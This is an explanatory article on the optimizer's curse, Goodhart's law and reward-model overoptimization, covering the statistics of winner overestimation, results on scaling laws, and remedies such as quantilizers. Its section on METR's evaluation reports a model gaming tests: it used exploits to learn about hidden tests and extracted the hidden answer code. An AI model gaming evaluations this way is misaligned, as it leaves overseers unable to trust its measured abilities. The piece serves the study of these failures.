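Random choice between trajectories of two different lengths does not by itself show that an agent lacks a preference, since an indifferent agent could also choose at random. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to improve one trajectory slightly and see whether the agent starts to favour it. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders work in much the same way, but in the ladders choices should shift towards the better version, or at least not away from it, whereas in this test choices between trajectories of different lengths should stay the same.

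## What goes wrong when the plan with the highest estimate is chosen?

Developers usually use a reward model to search for high-scoring answers rather than just to compare two. They either train a language model towards high scores or generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest. Planning programs search in a similar way. The highest of many estimates tends to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. A strong enough search can also find a worse plan than a weaker search would.

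### Why the winner's estimate is too high

Smith and Winkler named the overestimate in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They consider someone who estimates the value of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate. They define an alternative's true value as the expected utility that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. For example, a $50,000 consulting study might estimate a value that would cost millions to calculate. An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors average zero.

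Suppose three plans all have a true value of 0, and their unbiased estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Whichever plan the agent picks is worth 0, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This average is 0.56 with two plans and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers any unbiased estimates. Write $v$ for true values and $\tilde v$ for estimates. Let $w$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $b$ the plan with the highest true value. Then

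$$\tilde v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \tilde v_w - v_b \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is at least as good as $w$, and the second because $w$ has the highest estimate. Plan $b$ is the same plan whatever the errors are, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side is the winner's overestimate, so it averages zero or more.

The curse is weaker when the plans differ more. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate is 0.54, and the best plan wins 73% of the time. (The 2006 article gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after learning of an error in their simulation.)

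Choosing the plan with the highest estimate tends to cause less overestimation when the plans share errors. Suppose two plans are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the chosen plan is overestimated by 0.5 on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the average overestimate is zero. Simulating two delivery routes on the same days therefore reduces the overestimate, as well as making the comparison more precise.

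### A hundred plans

Suppose an agent has 100 plans. The plans' true values and the errors in the agent's estimates are both normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages about 3.5.

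True values and errors vary equally, so on average they contribute equally to a high estimate. The plan with the highest estimate therefore has a true value of about 1.8 on average. The best of the 100 plans is worth about 2.5 on average, but the agent usually can't tell which one it is.

The agent expects 3.5 and gets 1.8, but no plan on the list was likely to be worth 3.5. Its real loss is the 0.7 difference in value between the plan it chose and the best one. Choosing at random would have given it 0, so picking the highest estimate is still a good rule here. Considering more plans also helps. With 10,000 plans, the chosen plan's estimate averages about 5.4 and its true value about 2.7.

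### When a correction changes the order

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the agent believed about such plans before analysing them. If the true values are normally distributed around 0 with variance $s^2$, and the error has variance $e^2$, the corrected value is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \text{estimate}.$$

For the 100 plans, this halves every estimate. The agent now expects 1.8 from the winner, which is right on average, but the order of the plans stays the same.

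The order can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose true values again have a variance of 1:

| Plan | Estimate | Error variance | Multiplier | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1.6 |

Plan A has the higher estimate, but plan B has the higher expected value. The agent's remaining uncertainty about the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1, so there is about an 84% chance that B is better.

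This conclusion depends on how much the agent thinks the plans' true values vary. If their variance were above 7.25, an estimate of 3 would be less surprising, and A would still rank higher after the correction. Ben-Haim objects that the agent may have no good source for the distributions the Bayesian method requires.

An agent with many plans can partly infer how much the plans' true values vary from the estimates themselves. If 100 estimates have a variance of about 2 and the agent knows that the errors have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. This is a simple case of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler use this approach. Two estimates give very little information about the spread, so an agent with only two plans has to rely on a record of how similar plans turned out.

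### Errors that a search can find

In the examples so far, the errors are due to chance. But an estimator can also have faults that make it overestimate certain plans every time, and a wider search is more likely to find those plans.

Suppose a delivery company's simulator treats one mountain road as taking no time at all. One plan in 10,000 relies on this road. The simulator values such a plan at about 20, so it beats every ordinary plan, but it is really worth −5. All the other plans are like the 100 above. The winner's average true value is then:

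| Plans searched | With random error only | With the faulty road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −2.2 |

A small search will probably never come across the fault. At 10,000 plans, the chance of finding it is 63%.

People often discuss such cases under the name of *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law is that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to separate four causes:

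- *Regressional*: the estimate includes random error, as with the 100 plans.
- *Extremal*: the estimate works for ordinary options but fails for the unusual ones that a search reaches. Longer answers may be better up to a point, for example, and a reward model may go on rewarding length beyond it.
- *Causal*: the estimate relies on something that goes along with value without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
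- *Adversarial*: the system under evaluation manipulates the measure.

The mountain road is an extremal case. The Bayesian correction doesn't help here unless the agent already suspects such faults, because halving every estimate still leaves the faulty plan ranked first.

### Heavy tails

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. With normally distributed errors, the chance of an error above 10 standard deviations is about 10^−23. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x³, one plan in 1,000 has an error above 10.

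The most likely explanation for a very high estimate depends on how the true values and errors are distributed. Suppose a plan has an estimate of 12. If true values and errors both follow the same normal distribution, the most likely explanation is a true value of 6 and an error of 6, because two large deviations are far more probable than one enormous one. If only the errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is an enormous error and a fairly ordinary true value.

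A plan with a higher estimate can be the worse choice. Suppose a mistake adds 20 to the estimate for one plan in 1,000, and the errors are otherwise like those for the 100 plans. A plan with an estimate of 3 still has an expected true value of 1.5, but an estimate of 20 is almost certainly due to the mistake, so that plan's expected true value is about 0.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves results of this kind for reward models. Developers often limit how far training can move a language model from the original, and measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability. The paper shows that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying very close to the original and being no more useful. Such a model behaves normally almost all the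 time but occasionally gives an answer with a score that is far too high. For example, it can raise its average score by 5 by giving an answer that scores 1,000 once in 200 times, or one that scores a million once in 200,000 times.

If true value has no upper bound, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, loosening the KL limit lets true value grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two public reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about those models, but a reward model's errors are probably not independent of true value, and future reward signals may have heavier tails.

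### Searching against a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured how far developers could push a search before it did harm. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took their place:

1. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these choices.
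3. They searched for answers that the proxy scored highly, and had the gold model score the results.

They searched in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so that its answers score higher. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. The gold scores followed two curves:

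$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the search later lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Reaching that point takes many more answers, because d grows very slowly with n. If the peak came at 100 answers, the whole gain would disappear at about 5 million. With reinforcement learning, the gain would disappear at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

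Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance.

Random error of the kind in the 100-plan example cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls, because true value would still rise with the estimate, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors. Their experiment leaves out errors in human judgment, because it treats the gold model as right by definition, whereas people sometimes choose an answer that only looks good.

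*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

### How much search does the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, much like the 100 plans, and prove that the average gain in true value is at most

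$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true values, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given request. The gain is restricted by the KL limit or the logarithm of the amount of data, whichever is smaller. Developers should therefore let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it grows more slowly, they miss improvements, and if it grows faster, they risk over-optimising.

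They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, this fit was hardly better than one with ln M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), although both were far better than one with √M (0.803). As in the 2022 experiments, they used a model in place of people. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed set instead of training a language model to produce new ones.

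Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when optimising a fixed proxy ends worse than acting without any information. A robot that moves at random falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to suit it. They prove that, under certain conditions, a proxy is safe in the hands of a fully capable agent only if it contains at least

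$$\frac{D}{p_{\max}} \text{ bits}$$

of information about what people want. Here $p_{\max}$ is the highest average probability with which such an agent could bring about any one outcome. D is larger the further the safe level of value is above what the agent would achieve with a random goal.

Suppose safety requires a value of 0.5, the value for a random goal is 0.01, and the agent cannot bring about any single outcome with a probability above one in a billion. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Developers could supply that much, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

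The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. An extended version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but the values of different groups must still be unrelated. People's values are probably much more regular, so a proxy may need less information than the bound suggests.

### A score that depends on how one counts cheating

The language models that Gao and colleagues used were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. More recent models have manipulated tests of their abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

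METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate depends heavily on how one scores these attempts:

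| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A model that never cheated and had a horizon of 50 hours would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol by the first estimate and below it by the other two. Repeating the tests would not settle which scoring rule to use. Counting cheating as success overstates how much acceptable work the model can do. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR turned to other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks.

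### Limiting the search

One remedy is to stop the search before it reaches plans that the estimator overrates. In the example of the mountain road, a company that searched only 100 plans would do better than one that searched 10,000. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want can be used to do better than acting without any, if the optimisation is weak enough. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*.

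It is hard to know where to stop searching because the estimates keep rising after true value starts to fall. Someone therefore has to measure true value along the way, at least for a sample of plans. Aouad and colleagues' formula shows how the limit should grow with the data, but experiments are still needed to find the right starting point. Limiting the search also misses any excellent plan that only a wider search would find. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

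Another option is to search freely but rank plans by a pessimistic estimate. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such adjustments reduced over-optimisation, including a 2025 study by Audrey Huang and colleagues. If an agent subtracts one standard deviation of error from each estimate, plan A falls from 3 to 1 and plan B from 2 to 1.5, so B wins. This requires the agent to know which estimates are unreliable, and it would not catch the error about the mountain road if the simulator gave little uncertainty for the road's travel time.

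### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the AI alignment group MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), describes a different limit that Jessica Taylor proposed. A *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of plans that are ordinarily safe, such as the plans people would write. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks these plans by estimate and picks one at random from the top 10%.

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of the base distribution can pick any plan at most ten times as often as the base distribution would, so its expected harm is at most ten times as high. A satisficer has no such bound, because it could choose a faulty plan every time.

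A company that used a 0.1-quantilizer would choose the mountain road at most once in 1,000 choices, and the true value of its plans would average about 1.2. With a 0.01-quantilizer, the average would rise to about 1.8. With a 0.001-quantilizer, it would fall to about 1.7, because the company would choose the mountain road once in ten choices.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* explains the underlying assumption that people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If they did, the base distribution would already be full of those mistakes.

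Small risks also add up. If one base plan in a million is disastrous, a 0.1-quantilizer may pick such a plan once in 100,000 choices, and an agent may make that many. The quantilizer will also hardly ever produce a plan that people would be very unlikely to write. Quantilizing doesn't help someone who has only two equally likely plans either, because a 0.5-quantilizer takes the one with the higher estimate.

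### Evaluating the winner again

The simplest way to find out what the winning plan is worth is to estimate it again with new data. For the winner of the 100 plans, an independent second estimate averages 1.8, as does the plan's true value, because the second estimate wasn't used to select the plan. But the agent still can't tell from it which plan was best.

If no new data are available, the agent can split its existing data. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes making two independent estimates of each option, one to choose the winner and the other to value it. Each estimate then uses only half the data, so the choice is less accurate. The error variance of each estimate rises from 1 to 2, and the winner's true value falls from about 1.8 to 1.4.

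*Cross-fitting* repeats the procedure with the two halves swapped and averages the results. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares it with methods that repeatedly resample the data. Cross-fitting does best when the options are similar in value, while resampling often has a low average error when the options differ moderately.

All these methods assume that the second estimate doesn't share the first one's errors. More runs of the same simulator would still treat the mountain road as taking no time. To catch that fault, the company needs a different kind of test, such as sending a driver along the route. That costs more than a simulation, and if nobody can try out or reverse a plan, no such test is possible before adopting it.
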